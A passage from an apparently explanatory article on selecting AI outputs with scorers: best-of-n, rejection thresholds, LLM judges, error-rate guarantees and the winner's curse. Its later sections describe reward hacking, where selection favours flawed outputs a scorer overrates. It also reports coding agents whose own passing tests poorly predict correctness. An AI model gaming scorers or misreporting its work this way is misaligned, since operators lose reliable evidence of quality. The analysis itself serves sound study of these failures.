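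An operator could instead spend the same money on one longer attempt. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes the two usual options for coding agents as allowing more steps, or running several attempts and having a verifier choose which patch to submit. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares them using Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. By the symmetry argument above, the best of 50 attempts beats the best of 5 with odds of exactly 10 to 1, so a tenfold budget for independent attempts always adds 400 points. Four agent systems on four benchmarks kept improving as their sessions grew from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but beyond a certain length the gain fell below 400 points per tenfold increase. Beyond that length, new attempts are a better use of the budget, provided the system can tell which attempt is best. Elo also measures only how often one solution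 beats another, and the margin may be very small.

### Selecting for engagement in a live service

Benchmarks don't involve real users. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, tested best-of-4 on Chai, an app whose chatbots act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. They trained small reward models on user behaviour, such as whether someone continued the conversation after a response or pressed the button for a different one. They then randomly assigned users to a chatbot with or without selection.

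Selecting responses with a reward model that predicted whether the user would continue made conversations 23.6% longer and increased the number of users still active after 30 days by 12.1%. A reward model that predicted whether the user would keep the response instead of asking for another made conversations only 3.6% longer but increased 30-day retention by 24.7%. One that predicted both produced the largest increase in retention, 30.3%, with a margin of error of 4.5 points. Selecting for one form of engagement was therefore not the best way to increase another.

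Conversations were 6.9% longer with 8 candidates than with 4, and 13.6% longer with 16. But in a separate test, an artificial delay of two seconds shortened conversations by 6.1%, nearly enough to cancel the benefit of going from 4 candidates to 8. Irvine and colleagues stayed with 4 as a compromise between quality, cost and speed.

The experiment is strong evidence that selection can change how people behave in a real service. It did not measure whether the responses were true, whether users thought their time was well spent, or whether the conversations did them any good. Irvine and colleagues assume that people talk longer to a chatbot they find captivating and are more likely to come back to it. That is probably right, but a lonely user who cannot stop talking to a chatbot also has longer conversations and returns more often.

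### High agreement, poor choices

Before using an LLM judge to select responses, teams often check how well its scores correlate with trusted scores across a large set of responses. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that this check can be badly misleading. The main experiment used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four candidate responses from Llama models, and GPT-5 rated each response from 0 to 100. Reference scores that came with the data stood in for true quality.

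The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all the responses, which many teams would accept. But the judge picked the best of the four candidates only 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice.

Scores vary because some prompts get better responses than others, and because some candidates are better than others for the same prompt. Suppose two responses to an easy question have true qualities of 0.9 and 0.8, and two responses to a hard question have 0.3 and 0.2. A judge scores the first pair 0.8 and 0.9, and the second pair 0.2 and 0.3. Across all four responses, its scores have a correlation of 0.95 with true quality because it correctly scores the responses to the easy question higher, but it would choose the worse response to each question. The candidates in best-of-n all answer the same prompt, so distinguishing easy prompts from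 hard ones doesn't help the judge choose between them.

In Landesberg's data, 81% of the variance in the reference scores was between prompts and only 19% was between candidates for the same prompt. Subtracting each prompt's average from its scores isolates the differences between candidates, which are what matter for selection. The correlation between the remaining values, called the *within-prompt correlation*, was only 0.27.

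Landesberg also measures the *recovery rate*, which is how much of the possible gain from selection the scorer delivers:

recovery = (quality of the scorer's choices − quality of random choices) / (quality of the best candidates − quality of random choices)

If four candidates have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a perfect scorer delivers 0.90 and a random choice delivers 0.74 on average, so selection can gain at most 0.16. A judge that gives all four the same score leaves the choice random and recovers 0% of that gain, even if it is excellent at telling easy prompts from hard ones. A judge that always picks the second-best candidate delivers 0.70, which is worse than choosing at random, and its recovery is about −27%. GPT-5's recovery over the 5,000 prompts was 21.0%, which in this example would mean an average quality of just under 0.78.

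Ties were a large part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 possible ratings and gave both responses the same rating in 67% of pairs. On a sample of 500 prompts, at least two candidates shared the top score 99% of the time. Averaging five ratings of each response cut this to 29%, but the share of correct choices rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so breaking the ties must often have selected a worse response. Re-rating only the top two candidates when their scores were close gave nearly the same result with fewer than half as many ratings.

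Other judges did better, or worse, on a shared set of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Within-prompt correlation is lower than overall correlation for every judge. Overall correlation puts these five judges in the right order, so it has some use for comparing judges on the same data, but it can't show how much a judge will gain. Landesberg estimates that recovering half of the possible gain in best-of-4 takes a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42, and recovering three quarters takes 0.76. These estimates are rough, especially at the low end. A correlation of 0.17 is supposed to recover 25% of the gain, but GPT-5 had a correlation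 of 0.27 and recovered less than 25%.

The choice of test responses can make a judge look far better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt's candidates, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, but it was no better at choosing among the four serious candidates. Rescaling the scores can have the same effect. Adjusting the five judges' scores to match the reference scale raised their overall correlation by about 23% on average, but recovery barely changed because the adjustment kept the candidates in the same order.

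### Comparing candidates directly

A judge that gives two responses the same rating may still be able to pick the better one when asked to compare them directly. Landesberg tested this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs. Ratings tied on 59.8% of the pairs and direct comparisons on only 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% with ratings to 61.2% with direct comparisons. The set included 500 pairs with a deliberately unhelpful response, which made both methods look better, but both were tested on the same pairs. Where the ratings had tied and the reference scores had not, the direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time, so GPT-5 could evidently tell apart many responses it had rated the same.

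With four candidates, the advantage of comparing pairs is much less certain. Landesberg had judges compare all six possible pairs and count the wins. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 12.3% of the possible gain this way, against 26.2% with ordinary ratings. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 68.6% against 79.8%. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens, not counting the extra tokens needed to show each pair in both orders to cancel position bias. In a larger test on 3,741 prompts, comparisons did better, recovering 51.3% against 20.7%, but almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons.

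The small tests are weak evidence. GPT-5's ratings recovered 79.8% on those 40 prompts and 21.0% in the main experiment, too large a difference for the two sets of figures to be comparable. Direct comparison looks like a good choice for best-of-2, but for larger n an operator has to try both methods.

### What to measure before relying on a scorer

A useful test starts with prompts from the service itself and several candidates for each, written by the generator the service will use. Landesberg's main experiment mixed candidates from different models and system prompts. Most services sample repeatedly from one model, and those responses may be harder to tell apart. A pilot with a single generator had a higher overall correlation than the main experiment, at 0.70, but a recovery rate of only 2.2%. The pilot covered just 24 prompts, so that rate is imprecise, but it suggests that results from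 mixed candidates may not carry over to a single generator.

People, or a scorer known to be much more reliable, then assess every candidate. The operator first calculates how much better the best candidate is than the average one. If the difference is small, even a perfect scorer could add almost nothing, and the operator can stop generating extra candidates. Otherwise, the recovery rate at the intended n shows how much of the difference the scorer captures. If the result is poor, the tie rate and the within-prompt correlation help to explain why. When there are many ties, finer scores or direct comparisons may help, while a low correlation with few ties means that the scorer is ranking the candidates badly. With a large enough pool, Nakano and colleagues' method also gives the results for every smaller n without further sampling or assessment.

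The test needs many prompts to distinguish between similar judges. Landesberg used reference scores for about 500 of the 5,000 prompts to estimate GPT-5's recovery, and got 23.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 17.3% to 29.1%. That interval is narrow enough to show that the judge beats random choice, but too wide to choose between two judges that differ by a few points.

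## Rejecting responses that score too low

Users see fewer bad responses with a rejection threshold than with best-of-n alone, but some requests go unanswered unless the system has another way to handle them. Because the threshold also rejects some good responses, the operator has to decide how many of those to give up to avoid one bad one.

### Two kinds of error

A bad response that passes the threshold is a *false accept*, and a good response that falls below it is a *false rejection*. Raising the threshold reduces false accepts but adds false rejections. Only a scorer that perfectly separates good responses from bad ones could avoid both.

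Scorers differ in whether they more often accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, cites a test in which an LLM verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on a set of maths problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. In a separate test, a reward model for maths accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong answers in the second test were artificial corruptions, which may be easier to catch than real mistakes.

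Whether it is worse to accept a wrong response or reject a correct one depends on the use. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, which checks mathematical arguments. Its developers want it to reject as many wrong solutions as possible while rejecting no more than a small, fixed share of correct ones. They prioritise strictness because their systems build new results on earlier ones, so a few false lemmas can ruin a long run.

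The false-accept rate is the percentage of bad responses that pass the check. It is easy to confuse with the share of delivered responses that are bad, which is what users notice. That share also depends on how many bad responses the generator writes and how often the system tries again.

### What trying again costs

Suppose a scorer passes 90% of good responses and 20% of bad ones. Half of the prompts are easy, and 70% of the generator's responses to them are good. The other half are hard, and 20% of the responses to them are good. Without a threshold, 45% of delivered responses would be good.

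With a threshold and one attempt per prompt, 63% of easy prompts get a good answer (0.9 × 0.7) and 6% get a bad one (0.2 × 0.3). For hard prompts, the figures are 18% and 16%. Over all prompts, 40.5% get a good answer, 11% get a bad one and 48.5% get none. Of the answers delivered, 78.6% are good (40.5/51.5).

An operator who dislikes leaving nearly half of the prompts unanswered could have the generator keep trying until a response passes. Every prompt then gets an answer, but only 72.1% of the answers are good. A response that passes is good 91.3% of the time if the prompt is easy and 52.9% of the time if it is hard, however many attempts it took. Responses to hard prompts fail more often, so hard prompts make up 68% of those still unanswered after one attempt and 82% after two. Retrying therefore mostly adds answers to hard prompts, where a response that passes is less likely to be good.

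Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the probability that a prompt has received a good answer after at most N attempts:

S_N = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here a is the probability that an attempt is both good and accepted, and s is the probability that it is accepted. The second factor is the probability that at least one of N attempts is accepted, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The first factor, a/s, does not depend on N, so the product cannot exceed a/s however many attempts are made.

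Whether more attempts are worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad answer does. The last column of the table counts a good answer as 1, no answer as 0 and a bad answer as −2. On that scale, one attempt is worth 0.405 − 2 × 0.11 = 0.185 per prompt.

| Attempts allowed | Prompts that get an answer | Delivered answers that are good | Value per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.5% | 78.6% | 0.185 |
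| 2 | 73.4% | 76.6% | 0.218 |
| 3 | 84.1% | 75.1% | 0.212 |
| 5 | 93.6% | 73.4% | 0.188 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 72.1% | 0.164 |

Two attempts are best, and unlimited attempts are worse than one, even if computing costs nothing. If the harm from a bad answer is c times the benefit of a good one, an answer is worth delivering only when its chance of being good exceeds c/(1 + c), which is two thirds here. For answers that pass on hard prompts, the chance is well below that, and delivering one reduces total value by 0.41 on average. An operator who could recognise hard prompts in advance would decline them all and retry only the easy ones, for a value of 0.37 per prompt. In this example, that ability adds far more value than any number of extra attempts.

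On most benchmarks, however, a missing answer counts the same as a wrong one. Rejecting a response therefore can't improve the result unless there is another response to use instead, and it may lose a correct answer. In Iyengar's data from a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, single attempts solved 32.5% of the problems. Discarding every patch that an LLM verifier scored below 0.5 cut this to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct patches and the agent had no second attempt. Iyengar's planning method, which picks settings from a small labelled pilot, used no threshold for one attempt, a lenient one for two and a stricter one for four or more.

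### Retrying as a form of optimisation

Retrying can look gentler than best-of-n because the system never compares candidates and simply takes the first that passes. But it applies selection pressure too, as in the earlier example of discarding responses until one cites a source. If a share p of responses pass, the KL divergence is

KL = −ln p

OpenAI states this result for any procedure that takes the first sample from an accepted set, and *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) derives it for language models. If one response in ten passes, retrying until one passes applies 2.3 nats, about the same as best-of-26, but takes only ten attempts on average. In *ROC-N-Reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved that retrying is more accurate than best-of-n for the same amount of computing, although both approach the same accuracy as computing grows without limit. They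 also showed that results with little computing generally cannot predict results with a lot, so a trial should allow as many attempts as the finished service will.

A fixed threshold applies the most selection pressure to prompts where good responses are rarest. In the example above, 69% of responses to easy prompts pass, a pressure of 0.37 nats, compared with 34% and 1.08 nats for hard prompts. If the generator cannot answer a prompt, it will keep trying until a bad response passes, which takes five attempts on average if the scorer passes 20% of bad responses. Limiting the number of attempts leaves more of these prompts unanswered, but does not improve the responses that pass.

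### The ceiling in a coding experiment

In 2024 many researchers hoped that a cheap, weak model could match a strong one by rewriting its code until the code passed a set of tests. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. It used the original tests as the scorer and measured true quality with HumanEval+ and MBPP+, versions to which other researchers had added many more tests. The added tests revealed false accepts, which are wrong programs that pass the original tests. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per task for HumanEval+ and 50 for MBPP+.

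Among programs that passed the original tests, those by weaker models failed the extended ones more often. This sets the same kind of ceiling as a/s in Iyengar's formula. If 80% of a weak model's passing programs are correct, no number of retries will take it above 80%, and a strong model that is right 90% of the time on its first attempt will stay ahead. Often a weaker model could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. Tasks with poor tests accounted for most of the effect.

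To find the best limit on attempts, Stroebl and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct program, a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 for a false accept, and nothing if no program passed. They treated computing as free. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four of the Llama and Code Llama models they compared. With a high enough penalty it was zero, so it was better not to use the model at all. The reason was the same as in the invented example. Most tasks were either very easy or very hard for a given model, so after a few attempts only the hard ones remained, and false accepts became more common. The share of false accepts rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for Code Llama, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

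False accepts also followed style instructions less well than correct programs did, which the tests did not measure. The researchers had told models to follow rules about naming, comments, line length or function length. Poor style might therefore be a weak extra warning that a passing program is wrong. The researchers also read ten false accepts closely. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it converted decimals to whole numbers. The original tests could not detect this because they contained only whole numbers. Other programs failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs.

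The ceiling follows arithmetically from false accepts, so it applies to any scorer that has them, but the exact numbers are specific to the models and tests of that time. The experiment also assumed that the tests never reject a correct program. Stroebl and colleagues noted that this may not hold when a model writes the tests, and left that case to later work.

### Stronger generators and subtler errors

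As generators improve, scorers catch a smaller share of their mistakes. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's solutions. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions written by Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves, which is easy to notice, whereas a strong model is more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake.

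The difficulty of the problem, by contrast, mainly affected false rejections. The judges tended to work out their own solution and compare it with the candidate. On hard problems their own solution was often wrong, so they rejected candidates that were right. In the hard group, the judge's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of the false rejections.

Unit tests show the same pattern. Iyengar found that HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but they measured a different quantity, the share of passing programs that are wrong, which is higher for weak models. Both findings can be true. Suppose a weak model is right 20% of the time and 5% of its wrong programs pass. Out of 100 programs, 20 correct and 4 wrong ones pass,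 so 17% of the passing programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass, then 90 correct and 3 wrong ones pass, so only 3% of the passing programs are wrong.

The strong model's delivered programs are still much better, but the filter has improved them less. It raised the share that are correct from 90% to 97% for the strong model and from 20% to 83% for the weak one. Zhou and colleagues saw this in practice on 181 fairly easy maths problems, where filtering with GPT-4o narrowed the gap between Gemma 2 9B and the larger Gemma 2 27B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

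An operator who switches to a better generator can therefore expect the old threshold to let through a larger share of its errors. In Iyengar's comparison of two Llama models on maths problems, the larger model's wrong answers passed a fixed threshold more often than the smaller model's with 16 of 19 reward models. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often with only 9 of the 19, no more than chance would produce. Fixed tests have no threshold to reset, so the only remedy is to write better tests.

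### Checks that models write themselves

Few requests come with human-written tests, so many systems have a model write the checks. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write programs for 222 tasks, each meant to accept every valid solution to its task and reject invalid ones. They then ran the programs on 4,993 hidden cases. Every model's programs were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. GPT-6 Astra's programs, the best overall, rejected 94.6% of invalid solutions but accepted only 67.4% of valid ones.

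Most of the false rejections came from checks that rejected every solution to their task. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra listed the tools a valid solution could use but left out a permitted query about a customer's past disputes. Its check then rejected all nine valid solutions. The model had tested the check on a solution of its own that didn't use the query, but the check never passed that one either. Yin and colleagues suggest confirming that a check accepts a correct solution, then changing something the task leaves open and confirming that the check still accepts the solution. They have not measured how much this helps, but the first step alone would expose a check that rejects everything.

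People make such mistakes too. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in a set of verifiers that the researchers had built and audited themselves. Of these, 24 caused false rejections and two caused false accepts. In all but one case, the researchers first blamed the model under test.

The quality of machine-written unit tests varies widely. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) cites research that often found 34–62% of them invalid. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026), 13.4% of the tests by GPT-5.4 failed, compared with 65.3% of those by Qwen3-Coder-30B. Of all failures, 15.6% came from tests with the wrong expected answer. Standard coverage tools miss these errors because they measure only how much of a program the tests run.

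False accepts are a bigger problem when the same model writes both the program and its tests. *FeatureArc* (2026) had coding agents extend software in stages. In 73.8% of the stages, the agent's last test of its own work passed. Only 52.7% of those stages also passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages, so the agent's own tests were almost useless as a filter. Testing the right part of the project helps somewhat. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs of a coding agent and found that patches were correct 72% of the time when the agent's first passing test covered the file or module that held the hidden tests, and 60% of the time when the agent had run only a script of its own.

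One likely reason is that a model's misunderstanding affects its tests as well as its program. *Verification Trap* (2026) falsely told models that the lists in a task would always arrive sorted. The models then wrote fewer tests with unsorted lists, which would expose a program that relied on the false statement.

Developers can add tests aimed at known false accepts. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), researchers kept a new test only if it rejected a known false accept and passed the patches they still considered correct. These tests rejected 264 of 484 known false accepts. For many of the remaining tasks, every passing patch except the reference solution was a false accept, so the researchers had no other correct patch to check a new test against. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a model that searches for inputs likely to separate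 right programs from wrong ones. One such input exposed a wrong program that a benchmark's fixed tests had accepted.

Adding scorers helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of maths problems were accepted by at least six of eight LLM judges. Taking the majority verdict of nine judge calls instead of relying on one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On a set of difficult science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, the same change raised the share of correct final answers by up to 4.8 points. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that when a response must pass several checks in a row, the errors that get through are the ones the generator tends to make and every check tends to miss. Operators therefore need to measure false accepts on the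 generator's own errors, since errors invented for testing may be much easier to catch.

### Setting a threshold with a stated error rate

An operator can choose a threshold by trial and error, but labelled data also make it possible to promise something definite, such as "at most 5% of delivered answers are bad, with 95% confidence". Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses a procedure that works as follows:

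1. Collect responses that the system has produced for ordinary requests, and have people label each one good or bad. None of them should have served to train the scorer.
2. Fix the target error rate, the confidence level and a list of thresholds, from strictest to most lenient.
3. At the strictest threshold, count the bad responses among those that pass, and calculate an upper confidence bound on the error rate.
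4. If the bound is below the target, move to the next threshold on the list. Stop at the first one that fails.
5. Use the most lenient threshold that passed before the scan stopped.

The order matters because an operator who tested 200 thresholds separately and kept the most lenient one that passed would have 200 chances of accepting a wrong one by luck. With a fixed order, the scan can accept a threshold that misses the target only if the first such threshold passes its test by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time. The list should start at a threshold that a fair number of responses pass. If only 20 examples pass, the bound is too loose to meet a strict target and the scan stops immediately.

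The bound is easiest to calculate when the checked responses contain no errors. If the true error rate among accepted responses were e, the chance of finding no errors in 200 of them would be (1 − e)^200. That chance is 5% when

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) = 1.49%

An operator who checks 200 randomly chosen acceptances and finds no errors can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1.5%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one error more than 95% of the time. A single error would raise the bound to 2.35%. A bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks without an error, which few operators could manage. The simplest bound in Kotte's comparison, which also works for partly wrong answers, gives 9.6% for the same 200 clean checks, so the exact calculation gives a much tighter bound when every answer is simply good or bad.

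Conformal methods offer another kind of guarantee. They compare a new response's score with the scores of labelled responses, and the guarantee holds however poor the scorer is. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, apply this to batches of outputs such as machine-written X-ray reports, where "good" can mean that a report agrees closely enough with an expert's. They split the labelled data in two, train a scorer on one part and set the other part aside for calibration. Each new response then gets a value

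p = (1 + number of bad calibration responses that scored at least as high) / (number of calibration responses + 1)

If there are 999 calibration responses, and four of them are bad and score at least as high as the new response, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. A small p means that few bad responses score as high as the new one.

The last step decides how many responses to deliver. The system sorts the new responses by p, from smallest to largest, and finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most α × k/m, where α is the tolerated share of bad responses among those delivered and m is the number of new responses. It then delivers the first k. Suppose m is 100, α is 10%, and k is 60. The 60th value is then at most 0.06, so roughly 6% of all responses are both bad and score at least as high as the 60th response. About 6 of the 100 new responses will therefore be bad ones that get delivered,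 which is 10% of the 60 delivered.

This guarantee is an average over many batches, so any one batch may contain more errors than the target allows. Kotte's procedure gives a fixed threshold that meets the target with a chosen confidence, which suits a chatbot better because requests arrive one at a time. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) extends the batch approach to errors of differing severity, so that a report with one small mistake can count for less than a dangerous one.

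Kotte proves that if a share μ of responses are bad, and at most a share α of delivered responses may be bad, any system must hold back at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all responses. In the earlier example 55% of responses are bad, so a target of 10% means holding back at least half. A perfect scorer would hold back exactly half, delivering the 45 good responses in every 100 and 5 bad ones. Real scorers have to hold back more. An operator can do this calculation before building anything, and may find that the generator is not good enough for the target.

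### When the guarantee lapses

These guarantees assume that the labelled responses and the live ones come from the same process. Ordinary changes in use break this assumption. If hard prompts rose from 50% to 80% of requests in the example, the share of bad answers among those delivered after one attempt would rise from 21.4% to 34.1%, even if the generator, scorer and threshold stayed the same. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another. In the 16 cases where the model's error rate on the second dataset exceeded the target, the error rate among delivered answers still exceeded it in 14.

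The guarantee can fail even when the questions stay the same. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) considers a model that developers calibrate while it answers alone, then deploy where it reads other AI agents' answers before giving its own. Those answers influence the model's, so the original calibration no longer applies.

Retrying has a similar effect. In the example, an operator who labelled only first attempts would find that 21.4% of accepted answers were bad, but if the live system retried until an answer passed, 27.9% would be bad. Best-of-n also changes which responses reach the threshold, so the labelled examples should be final outputs of the whole procedure, run with the same number of candidates and retries as in live use. After launch, labelling a random sample of delivered answers every week or so would show whether the error rate is still on target.

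Even a valid guarantee covers only the average. In the example, 8.7% of the answers delivered for easy prompts are bad, compared with 47.1% for hard ones. A user who sends mostly hard prompts therefore gets bad answers much more often than the average.

### Alternatives to another attempt

When a response fails, the system can also decline to answer, pass the request to a person or send it to a stronger model. Declining takes the least work and makes sense when a wrong answer would do more harm than none. The system should choose another option only if it expects a better result than declining would give. In the example, answers delivered on the first attempt are worth 0.36 on average, those on the second 0.15 and those on the third −0.06. After two failures, the system should therefore decline rather than try the same generator again.

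Handing a case to a person is worthwhile if their answer, minus the cost of their time, is worth more than another attempt. Gui and colleagues propose having human experts evaluate the X-ray reports that their method does not select. The people who take over will get unusually difficult cases. In the example, 68% of the prompts rejected after one attempt are hard, compared with half of all prompts, so an operator who estimates staff time from average requests will probably set aside too little.

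A stronger model can take over some of this work. Suppose it answers 95% of easy prompts and 60% of hard ones well, but its errors are subtler, so the scorer passes 40% of them, compared with 20% of the first model's. Sending it every prompt that the first model failed once would raise the value per prompt from 0.185 to 0.38, not counting the cost of the extra calls. A second attempt by the first model would raise it only to 0.218.

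A second model of similar strength would probably help much less, because models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B across maths problems. Mixing the two raised the share of problems that at least one attempt solved by only 1.6 points, compared with the roughly 5 points expected if their failures had been independent.

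The same idea can reduce the cost of scoring. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) describes a chain of LLM judges in which a cheap judge decides the cases where its confidence is high enough and passes the rest to a stronger one. The researchers set the required confidence from labelled data so that the verdicts agree with people's at a guaranteed rate. The chain often agreed with people more closely than the strongest judge did alone, and it cost much less to run.

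## Why stronger selection can lower true quality

Whether a system delivers the highest-scoring candidate or the first one to pass a threshold, the scores of the responses it delivers tend to overstate their quality. This is the *winner's curse*, a term from auctions. Suppose ten companies each estimate the value of an oil field and bid for it. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest bidder has probably overestimated the value and will pay too much. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to best-of-n. A candidate can win because it is good or because the scorer overrates it, and most winners benefit from both.

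### Disappointment without decline

In the simplest case, a score is the response's true quality X plus random noise Z. Both are normally distributed (they follow a bell curve), they are independent of each other, and both average zero. Gao and colleagues give the expected quality of a response with a known score:

expected quality = score × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Var stands for variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The formula comes from choosing the number k that makes the remainder, X − k × score, uncorrelated with the score. This k is the covariance of quality and score divided by the variance of the score. The covariance is Var(X), because the noise is unrelated to quality, and the variance of the score is Var(X) + Var(Z), so k = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)). Uncorrelated normal variables are also independent, so the remainder averages zero whatever the score is, and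 the expected quality is k × score.

Suppose quality and noise both have a standard deviation of 1, so k is one half. The highest-scoring of 16 candidates then has an average score of 2.5, of which 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is noise.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same relationship for AI systems that propose changes to themselves and keep the one that tests best. It identifies the result with the breeder's equation, which predicts how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit. Accepting any change that scores above a threshold also favours measurements that are too high. A change that does harm of size 1, measured with noise that has a standard deviation of 1, will appear beneficial about 16% of the time, and in those cases the measurement will be too high by 1.53 on average. Operators should therefore not judge the quality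 of delivered responses by the scores used to select them. A second scorer whose errors are independent of the first one's gives a fairer estimate.

But k is always positive, so a higher score means a higher expected quality however noisy the scorer is. If the noise had nine times the variance of quality, the response selected from 16 candidates would have an average score of 5.6 and an average quality of 0.56, which is still better than the average of 0 for an unselected response. Adding candidates always raises expected quality, but by less each time. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that the average best of n standard normal values grows roughly like √(2 ln n). In the example with equal variances, reaching an average quality of 1 takes about 8 candidates and reaching 2 takes about 256. This kind of noise explains why selected responses are worse than their scores suggest, but it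 can't explain why stronger selection would lower quality.

### A rare flaw that scores highly

Now take a scorer with no noise at all. It measures every response perfectly, except that 1% of responses have a flaw, such as a convincing invented citation, which it scores above everything else. The true quality of a flawed response is −2, worse than about 98% of the others, whose quality follows the same bell curve as before. If none of the n candidates has the flaw, the system delivers the best one. Otherwise it delivers a flawed one. The chance that none has it is 0.99^n, so the expected quality is

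0.99^n × (average best of n) − 2 × (1 − 0.99^n)

| Candidates (n) | Noisy scorer: average quality delivered | Scorer with a rare flaw: chance of delivering a flawed response | Scorer with a rare flaw: average quality delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 3.9% | 0.91 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 14.9% | 1.21 |
| 64 | 1.66 | 47.4% | 0.28 |
| 256 | 2.00 | 92.4% | −1.63 |

With the second scorer, quality peaks at 13 candidates. At about 80, selection is no better than delivering the first response, and at 256 it is far worse. The winner's score keeps rising as candidates are added, so an operator who looks only at scores would think quality was still improving.

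The flawed scorer is better than the noisy one by most ordinary tests. Given two random responses, it ranks them correctly 98% of the time, compared with 75% for the noisy scorer. A benchmark that counts correctly ranked pairs would therefore give it a much higher score. Choosing it would be right for best-of-4 but a bad mistake for best-of-64.

Real scorers are likely to have weaknesses of this sort because they learn from typical responses. If one response in 10,000 has a certain flaw, a training set of 100,000 random pairs will contain only about 20 pairs with it, and the reward model may never learn to penalise it. Selection then favours the responses on which the scorer has had the least training. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that at n = 64 about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer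 answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that extra length always helps, and selection can then pick answers beyond the length at which it does.

A test with few candidates per prompt will not reveal such a flaw. If a scorer goes wrong only on the top 0.01% of scores, the error can affect at most 0.16% of the responses delivered by best-of-16, so measuring quality at n = 16 gives almost no information about quality at n = 10,000.

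### Errors that depend on quality

The rare-flaw example relies on a separate class of bad responses, but quality can also fall when all the scores follow smooth bell curves. Whether it does depends on whether the scorer's errors are related to quality. They often will be, since a response can be bad in ways that also mislead the scorer.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the noise formula to errors that are correlated with quality. With Cov for the covariance of quality and error, the share of the score that reflects quality becomes

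k = (Var(X) + Cov) / (Var(X) + Var(Z) + 2 × Cov)

If quality has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4 and their covariance is −1.5, then k is −0.25. Each extra point of score then goes with a quarter of a point less quality, so even best-of-2 lowers quality. The two maths reward models that usually ranked wrong solutions above correct ones may have had a negative k. Majka and El-Mhamdi rule this out by assuming that quality varies more than the error does, which guarantees that k is positive.

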